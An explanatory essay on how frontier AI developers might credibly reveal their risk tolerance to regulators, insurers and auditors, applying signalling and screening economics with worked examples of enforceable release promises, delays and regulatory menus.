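# How AI developers can credibly disclose their risk tolerance to outside overseers

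## What risk tolerance means and why overseers cannot see it

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have to decide before each release how much danger they will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and, at the far end, human extinction. A developer's *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of such a catastrophe at which it would still release a model. If it estimates a higher probability, it holds the model back or works on it further.

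Only the firm knows the number, but it matters to people outside, who would like to watch a reckless developer closely and leave a careful one more or less alone. Economists call this asymmetric information, and they worked out most of the theory in more ordinary settings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, lists several: a borrower knows more than the lender about whether the loan will be repaid, a used-car seller knows more than the buyer about the car, and an insurance client knows more than the insurer about the risk of an accident.

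An *overseer* is any outside body that acts on what it believes about a developer. Overseers include regulators, auditors, insurers and the outside evaluators who test models before release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Depending on their role, overseers decide how deeply to inspect, how much of the developer's own testing to trust, what premium to charge, and sometimes whether a release may go ahead. All of them would decide better if they knew how much risk the developer was willing to run.

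### Two firms and one release

Suppose a release earns a developer $1bn. A *cautious firm* estimates that a catastrophe would cost it $100bn, counting lawsuits, the loss of the business and whatever weight its leaders give to harm done to other people, while a *bold firm* estimates $10bn. If p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss, the release is worth $1bn − p × L to the firm, which is positive when p is less than $1bn / L. The firm's risk tolerance is this threshold, which is 1% for the cautious firm and 10% for the bold firm.

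Before release, the firm learns that its model's probability of catastrophe is either 0.5% or 5%, each equally likely.

| | Cautious firm | Bold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a catastrophe, by the firm's own reckoning | $100bn | $10bn |
| Risk tolerance | 1% | 10% |
| Expected gain from releasing at 0.5% | $0.5bn | $0.95bn |
| Expected gain from releasing at 5% | −$4bn | $0.5bn |
| Decision | releases only at 0.5% | releases at both |
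| Chance that a new model ends in catastrophe | 0.25% | 2.75% |

Both firms see the same test result, and neither misjudges the model. They decide differently only when the result is 5%, but that difference makes the bold firm eleven times as likely to cause a catastrophe with any given model.

### Risk aversion, estimates and published limits

In economics, risk aversion refers to the curvature of utility, which is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a firm as the firm gets richer. A risk-averse firm turns down a fair coin toss for high stakes. Neither firm in the example is risk-averse in this sense, although most people would use the word for the cautious one. Both firms value an extra dollar the same however rich they are, and they differ only in how large a loss they foresee.

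Curvature does affect tolerance, though. Suppose the bold firm has $15bn of wealth and logarithmic utility, so that every doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. It now releases only while (1 − p) × ln 16 + p × ln 6 is greater than ln 15, so it stops at about 6.6% instead of 10%, even though the loss it foresees is the same.

The amount of risk a society should accept can depend heavily on its risk aversion. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can use AI to grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. The society should stop when the value of a year of life, now about six times a year's consumption, reaches ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2,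 which means that extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4%.

Even so, a risk-aversion coefficient alone does not determine risk tolerance, which also depends on the size of the benefit. In a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what chance of killing everyone would be worth taking in a single gamble for 10% growth. With a coefficient of 2 or 3, the answer is 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even someone with a coefficient of 3 should accept about 25%, more than ten times as much.

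The firm also has an estimate of the danger, which it compares with its tolerance. Ordinary risk management keeps the two separate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines risk evaluation as comparing the results of the analysis with criteria for acceptable risk that the organisation chose beforehand. Jones's model shows why the separation matters. The society with logarithmic utility is willing to gamble for 40 years when the yearly risk is 1%, but if the risk rises to 2%, it should switch the AI off at once, even though its preferences have not changed. An outsider who sees a firm release a dangerous model therefore cannot tell from the release alone whether the firm accepts a great deal of risk or is optimistic about the model.

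Other industries publish precise limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing only if they occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, as Ziosi and colleagues report, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. No AI developer had explicitly set a limit of this kind when Campos and colleagues wrote. Developers instead mostly publish capability thresholds, which are levels of skill in a model that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds stand in for risk, but they leave out how likely anyone is to misuse the skill and how bad the result would be.

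*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. The framework scored 0% for the process of defining a risk tolerance. The assessment found no sign that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept, and no comparison with the norms of other industries. Even if a developer states a precise limit, it may not keep to it under competitive pressure.

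Some of the confusion arises because "risk tolerance" is used in two ways. Campos and colleagues use it for the level of risk that society is willing to accept, which they think regulators should in principle set. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it for an organisation's own readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and does not prescribe a level. The release threshold fits NIST's usage because it describes what a firm would do, whether or not anyone else approves.

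### Why the number stays hidden

A developer's risk tolerance depends on how bad its leaders think a catastrophe would be for them, how much they care about strangers, and how much of the damage the firm could be made to pay for, since it can lose no more than it owns. Outsiders cannot inspect any of these directly. Campos and colleagues observe that developers define their tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most third parties cannot infer it from those choices.

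An overseer could in principle infer a firm's risk tolerance from its record, but only slowly, because catastrophes are rare under either type of firm and their absence is weak evidence. Suppose the overseer in the example starts with even odds on the two types and sees only whether a catastrophe happens. One model without a catastrophe raises the overseer's confidence that the firm is cautious from 50% to 50.6%. It would take sixteen such models in a row to reach 60%.

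A model that the firm built and then shelved would be far better evidence. In the example, it would prove that the firm is not the bold one, because the bold firm never shelves anything. Unfortunately, outsiders tend to miss such events. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a US federal bill, and concluded that regulators cannot reliably and independently find out what systems exist inside a company, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. The two state laws ask for summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to verify the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work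 on site with live access to monitoring data. A firm could also claim to have shelved a dangerous model that never existed.

The remaining option is to ask developers how much risk they tolerate, but every firm has reason to say it is cautious. In the game model of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), a developer earns a benefit whenever a user adopts its product and pays an extra cost if it makes the product safe. The developer does best when users adopt a product it has not paid to make safe, which is easier if it has a reputation for caution. Looking cautious can also lighten a firm's regulatory burden, which Ziosi and colleagues note that firms may already try to do by gaming thresholds and definitions.

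In the example, light oversight saves either firm $0.2bn. The overseer grants it only if it is at least 60% sure that the firm is cautious, and it starts out 50% sure. (A 60% cut-off makes sense if the overseer thinks leniency towards a bold firm does one and a half times as much harm as leniency towards a cautious firm does good.) If the overseer asks each firm which type it is, both say "cautious", so the overseer learns nothing, stays at 50% and refuses light oversight to both. The cautious firm misses out on $0.2bn because it cannot prove that it is cautious, which is a large loss for a firm that expects to make only $0.25bn on average from a new model.

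An answer like this is *cheap talk*, a statement that a firm can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain in their survey *Signalling* that cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. A patient, for example, has little reason to mislead a doctor about where it hurts. Here there is no such overlap, because both firms want light oversight whatever their risk tolerance.

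### Who moves first

In game theory, a player's *type* is a trait that the player knows and the other side does not. Kreps and Sobel give the quality of a car, a worker's ability and a person's propensity towards risk as examples. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to states, where the type is whether a state would violate another's sovereignty once powerful AI had given it a decisive advantage. For developers, the type is their risk tolerance. Game theory has two ways to reveal it, and they differ in who moves first.

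In *signalling*, the informed side acts first, and the uninformed side draws conclusions from that action. For example, the seller of a good car offers a long warranty. Similarly, a developer might pay for an outside audit before anyone demands one.

In *screening*, the uninformed side goes first and offers options designed so that different types will choose different ones. The Royal Swedish Academy describes the classic case, in which an insurer sells full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Clients who know they are accident-prone take the full cover because they expect to need it, while those who know they are safe take the cheaper policy, so the insurer can infer a client's risk from the choice without asking. A regulator could try something similar by writing two sets of rules and letting each developer pick.

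The order of moves affects the outcome as well as the label. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) shows that some contracts can make money while others lose it in screening games, whereas every contract breaks even in signalling games. This difference disappears if preferences meet a condition close to the single-crossing condition described below and some technical conditions also hold. Signalling can then produce any outcome that screening can.

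### What counts as a stable outcome

To predict how such a game ends, theorists look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a combination of plans and beliefs that meets two conditions. Each side's plan must be the best it can do at every point where it might have to act, given what it believes at that point. The beliefs must also follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, wherever the rule applies.

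Bayes' rule does not determine what an overseer should believe after a developer does something that no developer does in equilibrium. Suppose the overseer would assume that any developer inviting auditors in was risk-tolerant and putting on a show. Then no developer invites them, nothing ever contradicts the belief, and the arrangement is an equilibrium, though a silly one. *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, an MIT lecture by Magazinnik, treats beliefs after such surprises as free parameters. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) finds that applied papers are often vague about what they assume here, so it is worth checking a model's assumptions before relying on its predictions.

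In a *separating equilibrium*, different types of firm act differently, so the overseer can tell a firm's type from its action. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike, so the overseer keeps the beliefs it began with, as happened when both firms said "cautious".

*Partial pooling* is the case in between, where some bold firms imitate cautious ones. If every cautious firm sends some signal and a share q of bold firms copies it, an overseer that began at even odds will have confidence 1 / (1 + q) that a firm sending the signal is cautious. If two thirds of bold firms copy, that confidence is exactly 60%. The share can stay at two thirds if, for example, the signal costs a bold firm $0.1bn. At exactly 60%, the overseer is indifferent about granting light oversight, so it may grant it to half of the firms that send the signal. The signal is then worth $0.1bn on average, the same as it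 costs a bold firm, so bold firms are indifferent about sending it. Cautious firms keep sending it as long as it costs them less than $0.1bn. The overseer has learned something from the signal, but two in five of the firms sending it are bold.

Whether separation is possible at all usually turns on the *single-crossing condition*: the signal or option must be cheaper, relative to its reward, for one type than for the other. In the used-car case, if the owner of a bad car would accept a longer warranty in return for a certain rise in price, the owner of a good car would accept it with something to spare. (The name comes from the graph, on which the two owners' indifference curves cross only once.)

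A donation of $0.15bn to safety research fails this test because it costs both firms the same. If it earned light oversight, both would donate, the overseer's estimate would return to 50%, and the donation would no longer earn light oversight. A promise made before testing, never to release a model at 5%, passes if somebody can enforce it. It costs the cautious firm nothing, because that firm would hold the model back anyway, but it costs the bold firm $0.25bn on average, more than the $0.2bn that light oversight would save it. Enforcement is a lot to assume, though, when the firm does the testing. Kreps and Sobel also warn that single crossing does not hold everywhere, and that models of litigation, for instance, do not naturally have it. Anyone who wants to rely on it for AI developers has to show that a particular action costs a bold firm more.

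### Four views of what an overseer should do

One view is that an overseer should ignore what firms say and trust only actions that a risk-tolerant firm would lose too much by copying. A second is that the overseer should offer firms a menu of rules and learn each firm's risk tolerance from its choice. A third is that the overseer should rely on statements that outsiders can check, backed by evidence that a firm may withhold but cannot fake. The last is that the overseer should look for a way of deciding releases that works whatever the firm's risk tolerance, instead of trying to learn it.

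## The case for costly signals

The view that overseers should trust only costly actions began with an argument about schooling. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined employers who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. One group of workers produces 1 unit and the other produces 2. Education adds nothing to what either group produces, but an amount y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the more productive workers, who bear a cost of 0.75, but not for the less productive workers, who would bear a cost of 1.5. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education.

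The example works because signalling costs fall as productivity rises, an assumption that the encyclopedia entry *Signalling (economics)* describes as critical. It is an early case of the single-crossing condition.

Leland and Pyle (1977) applied the idea to finance in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*. An entrepreneur knows better than investors how good a project is, and every entrepreneur will describe their project as excellent. But an entrepreneur who keeps a large share of the project gives up the safety of spreading their wealth across other investments. That sacrifice is more worthwhile if the project is good, so investors can infer its quality from the share the entrepreneur keeps.

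A retained stake is harder to interpret when the hidden trait is risk tolerance. Leland and Pyle assume that investors know how risk-averse the entrepreneur is and must infer only the project's quality. An outside overseer doesn't know the AI developer's attitude to risk. An owner who keeps a large stake may think the technology is safe or may not mind the danger, and the second possibility is what worries the overseer. A bond that the developer forfeits only after a catastrophe would target the danger more directly, provided the developer has enough to lose.

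### Costly signals in AI policy

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the policy case for costly signals in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He thinks that developers and governments will cut corners on safety if they cannot tell whether their rivals are taking precautions.

Brundage's standard for "benign" requires outsiders to be highly confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe through an accident, misuse by others or theft of its technology. They should also be confident that its statements about testing and use are complete and accurate, and that it has no plans to harm anyone. This standard covers more than risk tolerance, since a firm with a tolerance of 1% could still fail because of poor security. Writing before the November 2024 US election, Brundage judged that no pre-release testing in the industry had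 come close to meeting the standard.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. The report describes four mechanisms by which such signals work. *Demonstrating Restraint* traces these mechanisms to research by Quek and Fearon on how states convince each other of their intentions.

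| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether the cost depends on later conduct | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
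| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers part of the cost by acting as it said it would | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's definition of a costly signal fits tying hands best, because a firm incurs sunk and installment costs whether or not it backs down. The usual way for developers to tie their hands is an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how such a commitment requires a developer to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability.

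### A promise not to release

The running example shows when tying hands works. Suppose that, before testing, each firm can make an enforceable promise, like the one described earlier, never to release a model with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe. This promise costs the cautious firm nothing but costs the bold firm an average of $0.25bn, because half of the bold firm's models turn out to carry a 5% risk and it expects to gain $0.5bn from releasing each of those.

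If light oversight is worth $0.2bn, the cautious firm makes the promise and gains $0.2bn, while the bold firm declines because promising would lose it $0.05bn. The overseer can then tell the two firms apart and inspect the right one. The promise doesn't prevent any releases, since the only firm that makes it would have held the dangerous model back anyway, so its only value is the information it gives the overseer.

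The size of the reward matters too. If light oversight were worth $0.3bn instead of $0.2bn, bold firms would start promising as well. An overseer that rewards promises generously to encourage them can therefore make them uninformative about a firm's risk tolerance.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The developer runs most of the tests and can interpret ambiguous results in its favour. It can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Let q now stand for the probability that the promise holds when it matters. The promise's expected cost to the bold firm is then q × $0.25bn. This cost must be at least $0.2bn to deter the firm, so q must be at least 0.8.

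If q is 0.5, the bold firm's cost falls to $0.125bn. If the overseer always rewarded the promise, every bold firm would make it, the overseer's confidence that a firm making it is cautious would fall back to 50%, and the overseer would stop granting the reward. If the overseer never rewarded the promise, no bold firm would make it, so a promise would prove caution and deserve a reward. The stable outcome is therefore partial pooling. As in the earlier case, the bold firm makes the promise two times in three, which keeps the overseer's confidence at exactly 60%, but the overseer now grants the reward with a different probability, r. The promise is worth r × $0.2bn to a bold firm, which equals the $0.125bn cost when r is 0.625.

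The cautious firm gains $0.125bn on average and the bold firm breaks even. Better enforcement (a higher q) would not reduce imitation until q reached 0.8. Below that point, the share of imitators stays at two thirds, and the overseer rewards the promise more often as q rises.

The overseer gains nothing from leniency here, because at 60% confidence the benefit to cautious firms exactly equals the harm from being lenient with bold ones. A half-enforceable promise is therefore much less than half as useful as an enforceable one for deciding whom to trust. But the promise still restrains imitators directly. Half the time, it keeps a bold firm's 5%-risk model off the market, which cuts that firm's chance of a catastrophe with each new model from 2.75% to 1.5%.

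Much of Brundage's plan amounts to raising q. He suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a developer's claims without publishing the evidence, and that governments could track computing power closely enough to make large secret projects difficult. He also proposes a worldwide system of bounties for whistleblowers, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. For instance, it would reward someone who reported that a lab was deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors. Ideally it would rarely pay out, because developers would expect to be caught and so be deterred. Brundage accepts that proving good intentions may mean giving up flexibility, and that some parties will find this unacceptable.

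### Why cost alone is not enough

The donation to safety research failed as a signal earlier because it costs both firms the same, and changing its size does not help. The cautious firm will donate at most $0.2bn to get light oversight, and the bold firm will decline to donate only if the donation is at least $0.2bn. Both conditions hold only at exactly $0.2bn, where each firm is indifferent between donating and not donating. At that amount there is an equilibrium in which only the cautious firm donates, but the bold firm would lose nothing by donating too.

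Donations are an even worse signal if the bold firm has more to gain from lenient treatment. Suppose strict oversight would also block one in five of the bold firm's releases at 5%. Avoiding strict oversight would then be worth an extra $0.05bn to the bold firm, for a total of $0.25bn, compared with $0.2bn for the cautious firm. Only the bold firm would be willing to donate $0.22bn, so overseers should be more concerned about the firm that donates more.

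*Demonstrating Restraint* finds the same difficulty between states. In its model, a country about to gain a decisive advantage wants to reassure a rival so that the rival does not attack first. Sunk and installment costs cannot separate a restrained country from an aggressive one, because the aggressive country plans to use its power afterwards and so has more to gain by avoiding the attack. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive country from posing as restrained would also be too high for the restrained country to accept.

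Even tying hands separates the two countries only if the aggressive one would rather fight at once than have the power and leave it unused. Otherwise, a large enough penalty leads both countries to promise restraint and keep the promise, so the rival is safe but learns nothing about their intentions. Developers are easier to tell apart because refusing to promise has milder consequences for them. The bold firm in the example faces stricter inspection rather than war, so it is willing to refuse, and the promise is informative only because it does.

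A developer's intentions can also change after it sends the signal, for example when new leaders take over. *Demonstrating Restraint* shows that a high enough chance of such a change can stop an otherwise reassuring signal from working. In the example, if a cautious firm had more than a 40% chance of turning bold before release, even a signal that perfectly distinguished cautious firms from bold ones would leave the overseer less than 60% confident that the firm would still be cautious at release, and so unwilling to go easy on it.

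Spending on safety can still reveal something about a firm's risk tolerance if its benefit to the firm depends on how much the firm fears a catastrophe. Suppose both firms would release a model with a 0.5% risk, and $0.25bn of extra work would lower that risk to 0.4%. The cautious firm values the reduction at $0.1bn, so its net cost is $0.15bn. The bold firm values it at only $0.01bn, so its net cost is $0.24bn. With a reward of $0.2bn, only the cautious firm does the work. The work is a reducible cost in CSET's sense. A gift of the same size would not separate the two types, because its net cost would be the same for both.

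Competition limits how much a developer can use costly signals. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that developers can send cheap signals without changing much about what they do, but may not be able to send costly ones and stay in business.

### The delay of Claude

CSET's main example of a developer giving up revenue to gain credibility is Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and says the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It contrasts this with the system card that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers received the card well, but CSET argues that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by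 pushing competitors to rush their own safety reviews.

Developers evidently care about such comparisons. Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. By her account in Fortune (2024), the comparison enraged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he also said Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of this choice.

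Whether a delay is the right kind of cost depends on what the firm gives up by waiting. Suppose both firms in the example have a model that carries a 0.5% risk and is worth, net of that risk, $0.5bn to the cautious firm and $0.95bn to the bold one. If a delay shortens the model's time on the market, the firm loses some revenue but also avoids some of the risk, which the cautious firm values much more. A delay that gives up 30% of both would cost the cautious firm $0.15bn and the bold firm $0.285bn. With $0.2bn at stake, only the cautious firm would wait.

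But if the firm eventually runs the whole risk anyway and has only lost customers to a rival, the delay costs both types the same, so it is no better a signal than a donation. The loss of the consumer lead that Amodei describes could be either kind of cost, or a mixture. Outsiders also depend largely on Anthropic's own account of what it was holding back and why, and a wish to avoid an arms race is not quite the same as a low tolerance for catastrophe. The case is good evidence that Anthropic gave up something valuable, but weaker evidence about its threshold for release.

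A later decision was easier for outsiders to see. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Selected technology companies got access to the model, so people outside Anthropic could confirm that it existed.

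Holding a model back has probably become more expensive since 2022. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a leading model earns well for only a few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. The higher cost makes a delay a stronger signal, but also harder for any developer to afford.

### Which outcome to expect

Delays of several different lengths would distinguish the cautious firm in the example from the bold one. The bold firm won't delay if doing so gives up at least 21% of the model's value, since 0.21 × $0.95bn is about $0.2bn. The cautious firm will delay as long as it gives up no more than 40%. If the overseer expects a delay that gives up 35%, the cautious firm pays $0.175bn to prove its caution. It could prove the same thing for about $0.105bn if the overseer expected a delay that gives up 21%.

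In the *least-cost separating outcome*, the cautious firm does just enough to deter the bold firm from copying it. In Spence's example, employers would set the requirement at just over 1 unit of education instead of 1.5. The promise is unusual because it can separate the two firms without the cautious firm giving up anything it wanted.

As in the earlier case where nobody invites auditors, there is also an outcome in which no firm makes a promise, because the overseer would take any promise for a trick by a bold firm. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed a test called the *intuitive criterion* to rule out beliefs like this. The overseer considers which types of firm could do better than they do now by taking an unexpected action, if the overseer gave its most favourable response. It must then rule out any type that could not gain, as long as some other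 type could.

Light oversight is the most favourable response to a promise here. Even with that response, the bold firm would gain $0.2bn and lose $0.25bn, so it could never benefit from promising, while the cautious firm would gain $0.2bn and lose nothing. An overseer that sees an unexpected promise should therefore conclude that a cautious firm made it, and reward that firm. Knowing this, the cautious firm promises, which rules out the outcome in which nobody promises. The same reasoning rules out the wastefully long delays, because a cautious firm could cut its delay to just over 21% without giving the overseer reason to suspect it was bold.

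The test is less helpful when the promise is weak. At q = 0.5, the promise costs a bold firm only $0.125bn, so the firm would gain $0.075bn if the overseer responded generously. The overseer can no longer rule out that a bold firm made the promise, so the outcome in which nobody promises passes the test. A stricter test, D1, still eliminates that outcome. Under D1, the overseer attributes the promise to the type that would make it for a smaller chance of a reward. That is the cautious firm, which gains if there is any chance of a reward, while the bold firm needs a chance above 62.5%.

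All of this assumes that the overseer reasons carefully about actions it has never seen. That is a demanding assumption, and experimenters have tested whether people meet it. Theorists also have other ways of choosing among equilibria. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture lists models in which the receiver sees signals imperfectly, must spend resources to observe them, or learns their meaning from experience. A real overseer can simplify the problem by announcing in advance how it will treat a promise.

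### When AI does the writing

Besides making promises and accepting delays, developers publish long safety documents, and readers treat the effort as informative. For instance, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's system card for that model stingy compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. One objection is that AI can now write long documents for anyone, so length is weaker evidence of effort.

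Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models this problem for job applicants. Strong and weak applicants write cover letters, and an employer sees the letters but not how the applicants produced them. AI saves weak applicants more effort than it saves strong ones, so it narrows the difference in effort that made a good letter informative.

These numbers are illustrative, not Vaccari's. Suppose each unit of a letter's quality takes a weak applicant 2 units of effort to write by hand and a strong applicant 1.5, and that being rated strong instead of weak is worth 1 unit of effort to an applicant. Without AI, strong applicants can prove themselves with a letter of quality 0.5. It takes them 0.75 units of effort, but would take a weak applicant 1 unit, which is as much as the better rating is worth.

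If both applicants now subscribe to an AI tool for 0.3, each further unit of quality costs a weak applicant 0.5 and a strong one 0.4, including the effort of editing. A letter must reach quality 1.4 before copying it costs a weak applicant 1, and writing that letter costs a strong applicant 0.86. Each unit is cheaper, but the strong applicant has to produce nearly three times as much and spends more in total than before.

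Strong applicants may decide that proving themselves isn't worth the cost. Suppose everyone submits a letter of quality 0.2, the point at which using AI becomes worthwhile for weak applicants. The letter costs weak applicants 0.4 and strong applicants, who still work by hand, 0.3. A slightly better letter wouldn't show that an applicant is strong, because above that point extra quality costs a weak applicant with AI less than a strong one without it. Strong applicants don't regain their 0.1 cost advantage until the letter is five times as good, which costs them another 0.4. If 70% of applicants are strong, the employer gives everyone 0.7 of the full gain, so proving themselves would earn strong applicants only 0.3 more. Everyone therefore sends the same letter. Both kinds of applicant end up better off than if the strong ones had proved themselves, but the employer learns less about them.

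Hiring data support the same conclusion. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies that found written applications were becoming less informative. One of them also found that employers were relying more on work histories.

Vaccari's model is about job applicants, so applying it to safety documents is an inference. If it does apply, a developer that has done little safety work gains the most from an AI-written report, and overseers should expect documents to become longer and less informative. The fit is imperfect, though, because a safety report contains factual claims, and a developer may face legal trouble for false ones no matter how little effort went into writing them. A careful developer's advantage also comes mainly from having run the tests rather than from writing them up.

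The model includes a second kind of evidence that AI makes only slightly easier to produce, such as a supervised work trial. Strong applicants use as much of this evidence as the employer can supervise, and use the letter only to supply the rest of the evidence they need. The closest equivalent for a developer would be a test that outsiders watch.

This objection applies much less to a promise not to release. The bold firm's $0.25bn cost comes from the models it would have to keep off the market, not from writing the promise, so using AI to draft the promise for free does not reduce that cost.

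## The case for letting firms choose among regulatory tracks

Supporters of screening would rather have the overseer write a menu of rules than wait for developers to send costly signals. The idea comes from insurance. Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) studied a market in which customers know their accident risk and insurers do not.

Suppose each customer has $100,000 and would lose $60,000 in an accident. The chance of an accident is 10% for low-risk customers and 30% for high-risk ones. Competition forces insurers to break even on each policy, so high-risk customers can buy full cover for $18,000. If insurers also offered full cover for $6,000, the fair price for low-risk customers, everyone would buy it and the insurers would lose money. They can offer the low-risk rate only on a policy too small to attract high-risk customers, which, assuming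 logarithmic utility, means just under $15,000 of cover for about $1,500. The two groups then choose different policies, which reveals their risk.

This leaves low-risk customers worse off, because three quarters of their possible loss stays uninsured, and high-risk customers gain nothing from it. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk customers admitted their risk, low-risk customers would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

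The arrangement can also collapse. If fewer than about one customer in seven is high-risk, a rival insurer can profit from a single policy that both groups prefer. But another rival can then attract the low-risk customers with slightly less cover at a lower price, so no set of policies is stable. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later found that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can choose what to disclose. A lone regulator avoids the problem because nobody can undercut its menu, but the problem might return if developers could choose between countries.

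### Regulating a firm with hidden costs

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that sets a monopolist's price and subsidy according to the cost the monopolist reports. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives a simpler version with two possible costs.

Suppose a firm's cost is equally likely to be $4 or $6 a unit, and customers buy 20 − p units at a price of p dollars. If the regulator asked for the cost and set the price equal to the answer, a firm with a cost of $4 would report $6, sell 14 units and make $28. To get an honest answer, the regulator has to pay the low-cost firm a subsidy that brings its profit to at least $28. This $28 is an *information rent*, the profit a firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its type.

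In general, the low-cost firm is honest only if R_L ≥ R_H + (c_H − c_L) × Q(p_H). Here R_L and R_H are the profits of the low-cost and high-cost firms, c_L and c_H are their costs per unit, and Q(p_H) is the quantity sold at the high-cost firm's price.

The regulator can reduce the rent by raising the price for a firm that reports $6. At a price of $7, the firm sells only 13 units, so the rent falls to $26. But a firm whose cost really is $6 then loses a sale that was worth making. If the regulator values a dollar of profit half as much as a dollar for consumers, $7 is the best price. The price for a firm that reports $4 stays at $4, because a high-cost firm has no reason to claim that its costs are low.

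The *revelation principle* shows that whatever a regulator can achieve through an auction, a negotiation or any other scheme, it can also achieve by asking the firm for its type and committing to give each type what it would have obtained under that scheme. The firm then has no reason to lie. Economists call rules under which each type does best by telling the truth *incentive compatible*. Asking the two AI developers how cautious they were failed earlier because "cautious" was the better answer for both. A menu of tracks addresses this by attaching a different burden to each answer.

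In a 1986 model by Laffont and Tirole, which Armstrong and Sappington simplify, the regulator sees a firm's final costs but not how much effort the firm made to lower them. The regulator therefore offers a choice of cost targets with matching payments. The more capable firm takes the efficient target and earns a rent. The less capable firm gets a looser target than would be efficient, because this makes it less profitable for the more capable firm to pose as less capable.

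All this depends on the regulator being able to pay firms. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find conditions under which a regulator that cannot pay does best with a simple price cap. An AI overseer that cannot pay developers has to reward honest ones with lighter rules.

### When the firm dislikes risk

The firms in these models care only about average profit. *Regulation of a Risk Averse Firm* (Laffont and Rochet, 1998) drops this assumption, which makes its model the closest of the classical ones to the AI case. According to Armstrong and Sappington, risk aversion moves costs further from their efficient level and reduces the firm's rent. It can also lead to bunching, where firms of different ability end up with the same cost, so the regulator cannot tell them apart by their choices.

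In a related result, Deneckere, de Palma and Leruth find that when the firm is risk-averse, the regulator's best policy leaves even the most efficient type of firm making less than the ideal effort. The published version, *Risk sharing in procurement* (2019), adds that the regulator should never offer a fixed-price contract, under which the firm bears every cost overrun. An overseer of AI developers should therefore be wary of a track that makes the developer bear all of a rare loss.

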